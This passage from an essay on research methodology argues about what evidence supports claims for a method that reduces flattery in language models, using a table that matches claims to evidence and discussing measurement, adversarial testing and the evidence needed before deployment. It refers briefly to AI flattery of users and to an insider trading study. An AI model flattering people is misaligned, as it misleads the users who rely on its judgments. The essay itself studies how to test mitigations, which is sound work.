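Some researchers will object that rules like these would stifle new ideas. A student with a promising method and twelve good examples can't hire readers or recruit a team of attackers, and if she has to wait until she can, nobody else can improve the method in the meantime.

The student doesn't need to wait, because the evidence required depends on what she claims:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
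|---|---|
| The method can reduce flattery | One real example, with all human help disclosed |
| It reduces flattery by a stated amount | A defined range, a random sample that others chose, and a count of every attempt |
| It is worth using | The same, plus a comparison with a simple alternative |
| It makes the model judge work on its merits | Changed inputs that separate this explanation from others |
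| It always works | A proof, or at least a long search by skilled people who know the method |

To claim that a method can work in some cases, a researcher has only to disclose what she did. She can easily report that she tried 40 prompts and change her title from "Removing flattery" to "A vector that can reduce flattery". Irving, Christiano and Amodei published their six-pixel debate experiment on roughly these terms, and it was enough to support a claim of this kind.

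Measuring how often a method works takes more effort than showing hand-picked examples, but often less than people expect. If two readers each spend three minutes on each of 300 pieces of writing, they need 30 hours in total, which a small research group can manage. Determined attacks by skilled people take much more work. Small groups could share that work by publishing their code and inviting others to break the method, as happened with the image defences.

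The objection still has some force, because reviewers and funders often prefer bold claims, and an author who writes "can reduce" may lose out to one who writes "removes". Readers may also ignore careful wording, as many did with the insider trading study. Journals and funders can help by accepting modest claims as contributions. Exaggeration can hurt new ideas later, as Dostert's forecast hurt machine translation.

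The standard should be higher when someone wants to rely on the method. A company that builds the flattery vector into an assistant for millions of people is in effect making a claim about how often it works, however modest the original paper's claims were. The company also has many real requests on which to test the vector, which the student did not.
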